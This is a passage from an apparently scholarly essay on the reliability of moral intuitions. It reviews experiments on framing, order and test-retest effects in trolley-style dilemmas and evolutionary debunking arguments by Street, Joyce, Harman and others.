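The third explanation, from Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann, is that the case people judge first affects which causal connections they notice in the second. In Push, the push causes the death, which in turn causes the rescue. In Switch, the lever starts two causal chains, one leading to the rescue and the other to the death. Someone who has just judged Push has been thinking about an action that leads to a death, and can find the same connection in Switch. But someone who starts with Switch has been thinking about an action that leads to a rescue without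 a death as an intermediate step, and there is no such connection to find in Push.

Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, tried to separate the emotional explanation from the causal one. They first repeated the basic experiment with 162 people and again found that agreement with acting in Switch was lower after Push (*d* = 0.60), while agreement with Push did not change. They then replaced Push with Drop, the trapdoor case. The gap between the two cases still depended on their order, but the effect was weaker, and neither case shifted significantly on its own.

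Next they replaced the victims with teacups. In one case, a toy train is about to smash five cups, and someone can divert it towards a single cup. In the other, someone can stop a toy truck only by throwing a cup at it. When 311 people judged whether the person should act, they found diverting the train less acceptable after judging the throwing case, and throwing the cup more acceptable after judging the diverting case. When another 333 people judged only whether the person had broken a household rule against breaking cups, order made no significant difference.

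Few people have strong feelings about teacups, so lingering emotion can't be the only cause of order effects. But the causal explanation doesn't fit well either, since it implies that the verdict on throwing the cup should have stayed the same, as the verdict on Push does. Mihailov and colleagues think their results favour the causal explanation overall, but they admit they can't explain why the verdicts on both teacup cases shifted. Several laboratories have found the asymmetry between Switch and Push over almost thirty years, and nobody has a fully satisfactory explanation for it.

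### Giving both versions to the same person

Experiments that compare two groups do not show exactly how many individuals would change their answers. In the disease problem, 72 percent of the group that read about survivors chose the safe programme, compared with 22 percent of the group that read about deaths. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 50 percent of people would have chosen differently after reading the other description. The figure could be as high as 94 percent, because people who move in opposite directions cancel out in a comparison of groups. It would reach 94 percent if all of the 72 percent would have gambled after reading about deaths and all of the 22 percent would have gambled after reading about survivors.

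For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argued in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021) that researchers should give both versions to the same people. They did so for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. In the experiments of this kind that McDonald and colleagues pooled, the average *d* was 0.67. One can't compare this with the 0.50 from separate groups, because researchers calculate *d* differently when each person answers twice.

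*Fallible but improvable* (2026) gives a more direct count. In its main experiment, 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The researchers considered the two cases in each pair morally equivalent, but people rated them differently 62 percent of the time. That figure includes differences of only one point. When the ratings differed, the average gap was about 1.7 points out of a possible five.

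Everyone then judged the cases again. Some people saw them one at a time, as before, and completely resolved 38 percent of their inconsistencies. Others saw both cases of a pair on one screen and resolved 52 percent. A third group also saw their earlier answers and had to say whether they were consistent, but this helped little, if at all. Some people noticed an inconsistency but left it alone, and others removed one without acknowledging it. Part of the difficulty may be that people recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments better than in their own. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in two experiments, with 814 and 1,623 people.

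Across all three groups, 30 percent of the inconsistencies stayed exactly the same size and 7 percent grew. Some people who kept an inconsistency may have thought that the cases weren't equivalent. Those who brought their ratings into line may have changed the better rating to match the worse one.

### Rankings that depend on the question

Showing two cases together can also change which of them people think is worse. *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 305 people rated two kinds of killing. In one kind, someone killed a person directly, with gruesome violence, and saved 100 others, while in the other, someone killed a person indirectly, through some mechanism, and saved five. Higher ratings meant more right. When each person saw only one kind, the indirect killings averaged 1.32 and the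 direct ones 0.13. When people saw both kinds side by side, the indirect killings averaged 0.50 and the direct ones 0.59.

The ranking technically reversed, but the second gap is tiny, given that individual ratings had a standard deviation of almost three points. The experiment is better evidence that the preference for indirect killing disappears when people can compare the numbers of lives. Someone who reads only about the gruesome killing may easily see that it is horrible but struggle to judge whether 100 lives is a lot.

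Landy and colleagues got a larger reversal by changing the question. They asked some people which killing was more right, the direct one that saved 100 people or the indirect one that saved five. These people chose the direct killing in 60 percent of the pairs. Other people did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing number to make the two killings equally right. If someone answered that a direct killing would have to save 20 people to be as right as an indirect killing that saves five, it follows that a direct killing that saves 100 is better than the indirect one. By this reasoning, the matching answers favoured the direct killing in 92 percent of the pairs.

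The gap also appeared when 134 students each did both kinds of task about two weeks apart, so it wasn't due to differences between the people in the two groups. The students favoured the direct killing in 53 percent of pairs when they chose or rated and in 86 percent when they matched. A likely reason is that filling in a number makes people think about numbers. Matching also requires an answer from people who think that no number of lives could justify a gruesome killing.

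In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) conclude from six studies with 719 participants that people construct at least some moral judgments on the spot, to suit the task. If that is right, a survey can't simply record a ranking people already had. But the conclusion may not extend far beyond dilemmas like these, which pit a horrifying act against a large number of lives. Few people can have decided in advance how much weight to give each.

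### From one week to the next

People also change their answers when asked the same question again. In the survey by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong about sacrificing one life to save five, 288 participants judged six dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7, and again six to eight days later. The researchers changed only the characters' names, to make people less likely to remember their first answers.

Participants gave a different rating the second time in 49 percent of cases. In 14 percent of cases they crossed the midpoint, reversing their judgment about whether the person should act, and in another 11 percent they moved onto or off the midpoint. In the least stable dilemma, 20 percent of people crossed the midpoint, compared with 10 percent in Push and 8 percent in a case about transplanting organs. More than half of the participants (54 percent) reversed at least one of their six judgments.

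The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, on a scale where 1 means the first ratings predict the second perfectly and 0 means they don't help predict them. If the weekly changes are random, about two thirds of the variation in ratings comes from lasting differences between people and about one third from random error.

Whether a correlation of 0.66 is high is partly subjective. Helzer and colleagues found the same correlation in 2017 and called the judgments "highly consistent". But they first averaged each person's answers over five dilemmas, which reduces random error, so answers to any one dilemma were probably less consistent. Still, answers to dilemmas about killing don't seem unusually unstable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared them with other questionnaires about morality, whose correlations over time were mostly between about 0.45 and 0.8.

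Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the participants back for a third session to see whether people had changed their minds for good reasons, and 241 gave usable answers. People who had changed a rating between the first two sessions were more likely than others to change again, though a change made for good reasons ought to last. Only 16 percent of participants said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas, and they accounted for about a sixth of the changed ratings. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change their ratings.

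Perhaps the judgments were steady and only the answers varied, because people clicked carelessly or weren't sure whether to choose a 5 or a 6. This could explain many of the small shifts. It explains the reversals less convincingly, because they averaged 3.6 points on a scale six points long and the researchers had already excluded people who failed an attention test. Still, people might be steadier when making real decisions, since no lives depended on these answers.

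Asking people about the same wrongdoing many times to average out random error may also introduce a bias. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) studied 607 American adults who came across the same reports of wrongdoing several times in their daily lives. Repetition made the reports seem more believable and the acts less objectionable.

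### The smelly room and the dirty desk

Psychologists reported that people judged acts differently when there was a bad smell or a cleaning product nearby. They proposed that incidental disgust, meaning disgust at something unrelated to the act, influences the judgment. In a 2015 meta-analysis cited by McDonald and colleagues, Landy and Goodwin found that such effects were weaker than many moral psychologists had claimed.

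These experiments were part of a larger body of research on priming, in which some minor feature of a person's surroundings supposedly changes how they think. Psychologists used to expect large changes from holding a hot coffee, sitting at a dirty desk or having a picture of dollar bills in the room, according to Knobe (2025) in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*. Many of these findings did not replicate, but framing effects did. Knobe therefore thinks we should stop treating framing effects as evidence that all sorts of small things change our judgments.

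Knobe proposes instead that people have several stable intuitions that contradict one another. In the disease problem, it seems right to choose the safe programme when the outcomes are described in terms of survivors, and to gamble when they are described in terms of deaths. It also seems obvious that the right answer can't depend on the description. Knobe reports having all three intuitions at once, much as people still see a visual illusion after learning that it is one.

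Contradictory intuitions can explain framing effects, such as why two descriptions of a disease get different answers, but they can't by themselves explain why people in the repeated survey answer the same description differently a week later. Something else has to vary, such as which intuition a person follows. Knobe could accept this, because a person's answers can change slightly at random even if dirty desks and hot coffee don't move everyone's answers in the same direction.

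*Fallible but improvable* reports that people who saw two equivalent cases together often gave them the same rating. This does not necessarily count against the comparison with illusions, because a rating records what a person concludes, and the cases may still have seemed different to people who decided to treat them alike.

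## What the shifts imply about the reliability of moral intuitions

If someone picks the safe programme after reading about survivors and the gamble after reading about deaths, at least one of those choices is a mistake, provided the descriptions are equivalent and only one choice is right. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on several of the experiments above, thinks mistakes like this undermine moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without being able to infer them from anything else. An intuitionist thinks we know that torturing a cat is wrong much as we know it is raining when we see the rain. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks moral beliefs always need further support.

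### The argument from framing effects

Demaree-Cotton sets out the version that Sinnott-Armstrong published in 2008, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know it, those intuitions are not justified without support from inference.
2. If framing effects influence moral intuitions, the intuitions are unreliable in those circumstances.
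3. Framing effects influence moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that they do.
5. Therefore, in those circumstances, our moral intuitions are not justified without support from inference.

This doesn't imply that the intuitions are false, or that no moral belief is ever justified. Someone who thinks it wrong to push a person in front of a trolley could still support that verdict, for instance with a principle they have other reasons to accept.

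The conclusion covers only circumstances in which framing effects occur. In 2011 Sinnott-Armstrong extended it to every moral belief of an informed adult, using a comparison with wine. *Sinnott-Armstrong's Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism* (Hermann, 2017) examines this comparison in detail. Suppose 60 percent of the wine sold in California comes from California. Someone who buys a glass there and knows nothing else about it should think there is a 60 percent chance that it is Californian. If they learn that 99 percent of the shop's wine is Italian, they should lower their estimate. But if they taste the wine and it merely strikes them as Californian, they should not change their estimate unless they are an experienced taster.

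Sinnott-Armstrong reasons about moral beliefs in the same way. He thinks research on framing, emotion, partiality and disagreement shows that a large percentage of moral beliefs are untrue. An informed person should therefore think that any particular moral belief has a large chance of being untrue, unless they have reason to put it in a safer class. But such a reason is itself inferential support, so no moral belief is justified without such support.

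Hermann objects that the wine buyer has a statistic but the moral believer doesn't, because nobody has counted the true moral beliefs. She thinks the experiments show at most what interferes with moral judgment, not how often it goes wrong. She is right that there is no overall count, but for particular dilemmas one can work out a minimum error rate.

### The least error a framing effect implies

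Suppose that a share *p*₁ of people choose some option under one description and a share *p*₂ choose it under the other, with equal numbers reading each. If the groups are otherwise alike, at least |*p*₁ − *p*₂| of people would have answered differently had they read the other description. If the right answer is the same under both, each of these people is wrong under one of them, and on average half of them are reading that one. So

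minimum share of wrong answers = |*p*₁ − *p*₂| / 2

In the disease problem, 72 percent chose the safe programme under one description and 22 percent under the other, so at least 25 percent of the answers were wrong. This minimum comes from framing alone, and it applies even if, as some constructivists think, the right choice varies from person to person. If the same programme is right for everybody, the error rate is much higher. It is 53 percent if the safe programme is right (28 percent of one group and 78 percent of the other) and 47 percent if the gamble is right. The additional errors come from disagreement among people who read the same description.

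Most studies report an effect size, *d*, which one can convert into shares by making two assumptions. The first is that people's attitudes follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same spread under both descriptions. The second is that the dividing line between choosing one option and choosing the other lies midway between the two groups' averages. Each average is then *d*/2 standard deviations from the line, and

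minimum share of wrong answers = Φ(*d*/2) − 1/2

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its average. For *d* = 0.50, Φ(0.25) is about 0.60, so the minimum is about 10 percent. Putting the dividing line anywhere else would make the gap between the groups smaller, and the minimum with it.

| Judgment | Shares in the two conditions | Minimum error |
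|---|---|---|
| Choosing the safe programme in the original disease problem | 72% and 22% | 25% |
| Average wording effect (*d* = 0.50) | 60% and 40% | 10% |
| Average wording effect, corrected for missing studies (*d* = 0.22) | 54% and 46% | 4% |
| Accepting Switch, before or after Push (2008 experiment) | 94% and 78% | 8% |
| Rejecting Switch, after or before Push (2011 experiment) | 68% and 32% | 18% |

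The calculation fails if both options are permissible. Tversky and Kahneman asked which programme people would favour, and a person who may choose either one makes no mistake by choosing differently on different occasions. The minimum for the disease problem would then be zero. Demaree-Cotton leaves the problem out of her survey of the evidence because choosing a course of action is not the same as judging it morally. The figures for Switch are less open to this objection because diverting the trolley can't be both acceptable and unacceptable, even if it is optional.

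The formula never gives a minimum error rate above 50 percent, which it reaches when everyone changes their answer. Andow (2016) points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing effects alone therefore can't show that intuitions about a yes-or-no question are wrong more often than right. They also can't show that these intuitions are right more often than wrong, because the formula would give a minimum of zero even if everyone gave the same wrong answer under both descriptions.

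### What repeated readings add

The same reasoning applies to people who change their answer from one week to the next. Between the first two sessions of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's survey, 14 percent of judgments crossed the midpoint of the scale. If the right answer didn't change during the week, one answer in each of those pairs was wrong, so at least 7 percent of all the answers were wrong. One can't add this 7 percent to the 10 percent from framing, because the same wrong answer might count towards both.

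The correlation of 0.66 between the sessions also shows how closely a single rating tracks a person's stable judgment, meaning the person's average rating over many sessions. Suppose each rating is the stable judgment plus a random error that is independent of the judgment and of the error in the other session. The two ratings then share only the stable judgment, so the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with it. If those two correlations are equal, each is √0.66, or about 0.81.

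The correlation of 0.66 between the first and second sessions is probably an upper limit on how much of a rating is stable. Some people may have remembered their first answer and repeated it, which would make their errors in the two sessions alike and inflate the correlation. The correlation rose to 0.74 between the second and third sessions, perhaps because people were settling on a view or because they were remembering their answers better.

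Correlations are also an imperfect measure of how often people change their minds. In the transplant dilemma, only 8 percent of people reversed their judgment, fewer than in Push, but the correlation was lower (0.61 against 0.72). This is probably because most people gave the transplant similar ratings, and correlations tend to be lower when ratings vary little from person to person.

The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, predicts how much one gains by averaging several ratings. If single ratings correlate at *r*, then averages of *k* ratings should correlate at

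*r*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With four ratings and *r* = 0.66, the reliability of the average is 2.64/2.98, or about 0.89. That average would correlate at about 0.94 with the person's stable judgment, compared with 0.81 for one rating.

None of this reduces bias. Adding a point to every rating would leave the correlations unchanged, so researchers can't use them to detect that everyone is a point too harsh, whether because of the wording or something in our evolutionary past. A researcher could alternate between two wordings so that their effects partly cancel. But the average would be correct only if the two wordings pushed people equally far from the truth in opposite directions, and nobody knows whether they do.

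### How many intuitions survive reframing?

Demaree-Cotton argues that premise 2 is too strong. A framing effect can be real and still change few people's answers, so it makes an intuition unreliable only if the intuition is likely enough to depend on the frame. Sinnott-Armstrong never worked out how likely that is, although he gave 45 percent as an example of too high a chance of error.

Demaree-Cotton used experiments such as one from 1996 by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron to estimate how often people's moral judgments depend on things like the order in which they read cases. In that experiment, Nick sells Kathy a car and lies to her about a likely defect. Of the people who first read a version in which Nick and Kathy were strangers, 88 percent thought the lie was worse between friends, compared with 66 percent of those who read the friends version first. Demaree-Cotton treated the difference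 of 22 percentage points as a 22 percent chance that a person's answer depended on the order, and concluded that 78 percent would have answered the same either way. Across thirty statistically significant effects, mostly of order, that second figure averaged 80 percent. She thinks this is probably reliable enough to give moral intuitions at least provisional justification.

McDonald and colleagues object that the difference between two groups' percentages doesn't show how many individuals would change their answers. It gives only a minimum, as it did in the disease problem. In Nick's case, as many as 46 percent of people might have answered differently in the other order (the 12 percent who saw no difference in the first order plus the 34 percent who saw none in the second). Demaree-Cotton's 78 percent is therefore the largest share of people whose answers could have stayed the same, and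 the true figure might be as low as 54 percent.

But her comparison with Sinnott-Armstrong's 45 percent is also too generous to him. If 20 percent of people would change their answer, each of them is wrong under only one of the two frames, so the minimum error rate is 10 percent, not 20. And, as Andow notes, the other 80 percent are consistent but not necessarily correct. Reliability could therefore be higher or lower than her figure.

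Demaree-Cotton's amendment to premise 2 still stands. An error rate of 4 or 10 percent is far below 45 percent, so someone who wants to show that moral intuitions are mostly or even often wrong needs more evidence than average framing effects provide. The philosopher Joshua May argues that framing effects don't undermine moral beliefs because they affect a minority of judgments in small ways. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, reply that the effects would be a problem even if he were right about their size. One reason, which McDonald and colleagues gave later, is that the acceptable level of error depends on what is at stake. A 4 percent chance of error may not matter in a quarrel about parking, but a hospital deciding who gets a kidney would have good reason to seek a second opinion.

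Several frames might also act on a judgment at once. If three independent influences each had a 20 percent chance of changing the judgment, it would have only a 51 percent chance of staying the same. Demaree-Cotton knew of no experiments that tested the effect of several frames at once, and in 2021 McDonald and colleagues still described it as unclear.

She also suggests that order effects may be less worrying if they only make people stricter, since they wouldn't lead anyone to approve of something wrong. But being too strict isn't always safer. If diverting the trolley is permissible, a person who wrongly thinks it forbidden will let five people die.

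### Are the descriptions really equivalent?

All of these minimums assume that the right answer is the same in both conditions. The psychologist David Mandel has questioned this for the disease problem, because people may read a bare number as "at least". If at least 200 people will be saved, the safe programme saves as many people as the gamble does on average, and perhaps more. If at least 400 people will die, it saves as many or perhaps fewer. Someone who reads the numbers this way can consistently choose the safe programme under the first description and the gamble under the second.

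Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that a listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions, because speakers don't choose their words at random. They call this information leakage. For example, people tend to call a glass half empty if it was full before. Similarly, an official who says that 200 people will be saved seems to be comparing the programme with letting everyone die, and may seem to be recommending the programme.

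Some evidence supports replies of this kind. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of the experiments, cites a 1995 study by Anton Kühberger in which framing effects disappeared once the problems were described more fully. It also cites a 1997 study by Kuhn in which seemingly equivalent wordings changed people's estimates of probabilities that the problem left unstated.

Mandel's point is more damaging to Sinnott-Armstrong, because on the "at least" reading people are comparing different outcomes. A leaked recommendation doesn't change how many people die, and it gives someone a reason to choose differently only if they trust the official's judgment. Even if critics have to argue case by case, as McDonald and colleagues insist, an objection that succeeded for the disease problem and its variants would remove much of the evidence for the 4 and 10 percent figures.

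Demaree-Cotton raises a similar objection to experiments that change who acts. In one, 53 percent of people without philosophical training said that Jim was morally obliged to shoot one captive to save the others, but only 19 percent said so when the scenario put "you" in Jim's place. By the formula, at least 17 percent of these answers were wrong. But readers know far more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's, and some of that knowledge could matter morally.

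Order effects are harder to explain this way. Reading about Push doesn't reveal anything new about the people on the tracks in Switch. It may remind someone of a consideration they had overlooked, which could make their later answer better, but then the people who read Switch first were missing something. The changes from one week to the next are even harder to explain, since only the characters' names were different.

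### From hard cases to easy ones

The intuitionist Russ Shafer-Landau replied to Sinnott-Armstrong by citing the belief that it is immoral to humiliate, rape and torture a child purely for pleasure. He thought that no change of wording or context would shake this belief, and no experiment suggests otherwise. Researchers mostly study dilemmas chosen because people find them difficult, so the error rate in their experiments isn't the error rate of moral beliefs in general. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* concludes that presentation order mainly affects marginal cases. Demaree-Cotton adds that, outside ethics, framing effects shrink or vanish when people have strong attitudes or are personally involved.

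On the other hand, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that answers to two general questionnaires about morality were only about as stable as judgments about sacrificial dilemmas. But many items on such questionnaires, like whether all children need to learn respect for authority, are open to dispute, so this is weak evidence about beliefs as obvious as Shafer-Landau's.

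Sinnott-Armstrong agrees that the belief about torturing a child is very unlikely to be wrong, but he argues that we have reasons for thinking so: hardly anyone disputes it, and it stays the same across emotions and contexts. These reasons put the belief in a safer class, as learning that a bottle came from a Californian winery does for the bottle, so they support the belief by inference. In *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?*, Ballantyne and Thurow (2013) restate this as a dilemma: a moral belief isn't justified if we have no reason to think it reliable, and it isn't justified without inference if we do. They deny that the dilemma defeats intuitionism.

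Demaree-Cotton replies that removing a reason for doubt is different from supplying a reason for belief. Suppose someone believes that it is wrong to turn the trolley and learns that framing effects are weak. They can dismiss an objection to their belief, but the weakness of framing effects doesn't imply that turning the trolley is wrong. This reply works if the evidence against intuitions was never strong. If Sinnott-Armstrong had shown that most moral beliefs are false, a person would need positive evidence that a particular belief was an exception, and that evidence would support the belief. So the dispute about justification depends partly on how often moral intuitions are wrong, and framing effects establish only a low minimum for that rate.

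Hermann rejects the terms of the debate. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, she argues that a morally competent person can't be mistaken in believing that torturing a child for pleasure is wrong, because someone who doubted that would have no standards left for judging anything else. In her view such beliefs don't need justification of either kind. This describes well how people treat the belief, but an intuitionist may want to know whether it is true, and the fact that nobody can seriously doubt it doesn't settle that.

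Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, defends intuitionism by changing which intuitions it relies on. Followers of Ross need reliable intuitions about what counts for or against pushing someone off a bridge, such as the fact that the push would kill an innocent person, but not about whether to push. Andow (2018), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, found that such judgments were fairly resistant to framing, but in one of his experiments only 72 percent of people agreed with a supposedly self-evident statement.

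Dabbagh suspected that some people had misread the statement as a verdict on the whole action. He repeated two of the experiments with 826 people, half of whom answered a clarified version that first asked what the agent should do, and then whether the death, considered on its own, counted against doing it. Agreement rose from 70 to 90 percent in one experiment and from 66 to 87 percent in the other. With the original wording, 91 percent agreed that saving five lives counted in favour of acting in Switch if they read that case first, but 62 percent if they read it after Push. With the clarified wording, the figures were 95 and 93 percent. About as many people agreed with the moral statements as could work out which of three men was the shortest, so much of the remaining disagreement may be carelessness.

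He changed several things at once, including the answer scale, so the experiments can't show which change helped. Still, they are good evidence that some moral intuitions stay stable when the cases are reordered. But these intuitions settle very little. Nearly everyone in the clarified experiments agreed that one death counts against acting and that saving five counts in favour, and both considerations are present in both Switch and Push. To reach a verdict, a person also has to decide which consideration is stronger.

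Andow argues in an earlier paper that framing is a problem for moral intuitions even when it doesn't change people's yes-or-no answers. He imagines John and Jane, who both think that it is wrong to claim benefits without a legal entitlement and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and Jane about the second, so they are likely to design very different benefits systems. Andow calculates that the order of the cases in Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment moved ratings of Switch by 0.95 standard deviations. An effect that large on how strongly people feel could change which moral theory they accept.

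## Evolutionary debunking and the possibility of shared bias

All the experiments so far compare one moral judgment with another. If everybody makes the same mistake about a case, whatever its wording and whenever they judge it, none of these comparisons will reveal the mistake. Let *T* be the correct rating of an act, *b* a bias that all humans share, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ the random errors in two ratings. The difference between the ratings is

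(*T* + *b* + *e*₁) − (*T* + *b* + *e*₂) = *e*₁ − *e*₂

The shared bias drops out, whether the ratings come from one person in different weeks or from two people in different countries.

Regnault's comparisons of air thermometers had the same weakness, which physicists overcame with a theory of heat. To find a shared bias in moral judgment, we would need to know what causes the judgments, which evolutionary biology partly explains.

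David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that a man loves his children better than his nephews, his nephews better than his cousins, and his cousins better than strangers, and that our ideas of duty follow the same order. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, points out that evolution explains the order, because we share more genes with closer relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed the idea as a rule in the 1960s. A gene for helping relatives tends to spread if

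*rB* > *C*

where *C* is what the help costs the helper in reproductive success, *B* is what the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For a child *r* is 1/2, for a nephew 1/4 and for a first cousin 1/8. Help that costs one unit therefore pays off if a child gains more than two units, a nephew more than four or a cousin more than eight.

If we ought to care as much about strangers as about cousins, nearly everyone may share a bias towards their family. But if we owe more to our relatives, our stronger feelings for them are roughly accurate. Hamilton's rule explains why we care more about closer relatives, but not how much we ought to care about them.

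A debunking argument tries to get further. It concludes that a belief loses its justification because its cause is unconnected with its truth.

### The burning cat and the proton

One argument that strongly influenced the modern debate doesn't depend on evolution. In *Ethics and observation*, Gilbert Harman (1977) imagines someone who turns a corner and sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. The person sees at once that this is wrong. Similarly, a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber may think at once, "There goes a proton." Both judgments depend on what the observer already believes, so Harman doesn't object to moral observations for being theory-laden.

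He thinks the two judgments differ in what explains them. A proton made the trail, the trail reflected light into the physicist's eye, and training led the physicist to judge that a proton had passed. If the training alone explained the judgment equally well, the judgment would be no evidence of a proton. To explain the judgment about the cat, we need the children, the petrol and the observer's moral sensibility, but we don't seem to need the fact that the act is wrong. A moral principle might explain why burning the cat is wrong, but it doesn't seem to explain why anyone thinks so.

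Harman thinks mathematics gets indirect support from physicists' use of it to explain their observations, even though numbers don't cause vapour trails either. He finds no case where purely moral assumptions help explain an observation in this way.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts often explain things. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sturgeon, "Moral Explanations"* (2009) notes, he needs only one moral fact that helps to explain a moral belief or an observation of any kind. In his best-known example, Adolf Hitler's depravity helps to explain his actions, which are why we believe he was depraved. If Hitler hadn't been depraved, he would have acted differently and we wouldn't believe that he was.

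The same reasoning makes the wrongness of burning the cat relevant. If the act had not been wrong, the children would have been doing something different, such as burning a heap of rags, and the observer wouldn't have condemned it. This assumes that burning cats is wrong, but Sturgeon can answer that the physicist also assumes a theory in which protons leave trails.

Sturgeon's reply may show that moral facts can appear in explanations, but his test can't detect a shared bias. A teacher who believes that writing with the left hand is sinful could argue that if a pupil's act hadn't been sinful, the pupil would have been using the right hand, and the teacher wouldn't have thought the act sinful. If we grant the teacher's mistaken belief, this argument is as good as Sturgeon's. By contrast, a physicist with a mistaken belief about vapour trails can check it by looking for protons with a different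 kind of detector.

### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street uses evolution to argue against moral realism. The argument in Street (2006), *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, covers all judgments about what is valuable or what we have reason to do. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which value judgments people make.
2. If realism is true, this influence is either unrelated to the truth about value or related to it.
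3. If it is unrelated, most of our value judgments are probably false.
4. If it is related, natural selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp the truth about value, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
5. Therefore realists must accept either that most of our value judgments are probably false or a poor scientific explanation.

To support the first premise, Street points out that people across cultures commonly think they have reason to survive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should repay kindness. A creature with the opposite values would run off cliffs, attack its offspring, and leave few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help others who have groomed them or shared food.

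Street thinks evolution shaped simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, and that these tendencies influenced the beliefs people later put into words. She doesn't think people inherit the beliefs themselves, such as "one ought to help those who help you". If we had evolved like lions, males might often feel that they should kill offspring that weren't their own, and females might not hold it against them. Our considered moral views would probably be very different too.

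Suppose a realist says that the selection pressures that shaped our values have nothing to do with moral truth. Street replies that our values would then match the truth only by luck, just as a boat left to the wind and tides would reach Bermuda only by luck. The realist may answer that we can reflect on our values and correct them. But Street points out that we can assess a value judgment only by using other value judgments. If selection has distorted nearly all of them, reflection uses distorted judgments to correct other distorted judgments.

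A shared bias could survive any amount of careful thought. Suppose everyone gives too much weight to family. Someone who wonders whether they do this might ask how a good parent would behave, and the same bias would influence the answer.

The realist can instead say that selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths. Derek Parfit suggested that evolution may have selected humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it selected cheetahs for speed and giraffes for long necks. Street calls this the tracking account. She prefers the adaptive link account, on which value judgments helped our ancestors by connecting situations with useful responses. The thought that one should return a favour gets a person to return it, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and returning the favour can be useful whether or not the thought is true.

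Street gives three reasons for preferring her account. It is simpler, because it doesn't require independent truths about value. It is also clearer, because it is hard to see how failing to notice an irreducible moral truth would harm an animal in the way that failing to notice a predator would. And it explains more, including judgments that many of us now reject. People tend to favour members of their own group, which probably helped our ancestors direct aid to relatives and to those who would return it. A realist who rejects the judgment behind this tendency can't explain it by saying that our ancestors perceived a moral truth.

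In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the main objections to tracking fail. But even if evolution could have tracked moral truth, a realist who wants to use tracking to rule out a shared bias has to know which of our evolved judgments did so, since the preference for one's own group presumably didn't.

Constructivists escape the dilemma because they explain truths about value in terms of people's evaluative judgments, rather than the reverse. In Street's example of a constructivist view, what a person has reason to do depends on which judgments the person would hold in reflective equilibrium. Evolution supplied many of the values that people start from, and the truth about value depends on which of those values survive scrutiny in light of the others. A person can still be wrong, for instance by mistreating outsiders in a way that conflicts with the person's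 other values, but the person's values can't be wrong as a whole.

On this view, our evolved values resemble the metal cylinder that used to define the kilogram, which couldn't have the wrong mass. The price is that creatures with other values would have other standards. If lions could reflect, and killing another male's cubs still fitted their other values, this kind of constructivist would have no ground for saying that they had made a mistake. (Kantian constructivists would disagree.)

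Some theories that sound realist also escape Street's debunking argument. On Peter Railton's account, a person's non-moral good is roughly what they would want themselves to want if they were fully informed. This identifies the good with natural facts, but those facts would change if people's desires did, so Street doesn't count the view as realist.

### Joyce and the witches

Richard Joyce's argument, also from 2006, is closer to Harman's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, which the philosopher William FitzPatrick revised in 2025, presents it in roughly these steps:

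1. Evolution explains why we have moral concepts such as fairness and guilt, and psychology and sociology explain how we came to apply them as we do.
2. None of these explanations requires any moral belief to be true.
3. We shouldn't believe in a kind of fact if we can fully explain our beliefs about it without supposing that it exists.
4. Therefore we should be agnostic about moral truth and give up our claims to moral knowledge.

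Beliefs about witches are a parallel case. A historian can explain them without assuming that witches exist, and the explanation leaves us with no reason to believe in witches.

Joyce and Street draw different lessons from similar evidence. Street thinks we do know that it is bad to break our bones, so she rejects moral realism, the view that moral truth is independent of our attitudes, because it would make this knowledge a lucky accident. Joyce is willing to accept that we don't know this. His argument is a problem for anyone who claims to have justified moral beliefs, whereas Street's is a problem only for moral realists.

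Both arguments rely on a history that nobody has observed. Street's argument is that realism is in trouble if the evolutionary facts are roughly as she supposes. Isserow, in *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism*, argues that we don't yet have the evidence to choose between histories that debunk morality and those that don't, and that this uncertainty may itself support scepticism.

### Singer and Greene on Push

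Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene use evolutionary arguments more selectively. They want to discredit the intuition that pushing one person in front of a trolley to save five is wrong, while keeping the intuition that one should save more lives.

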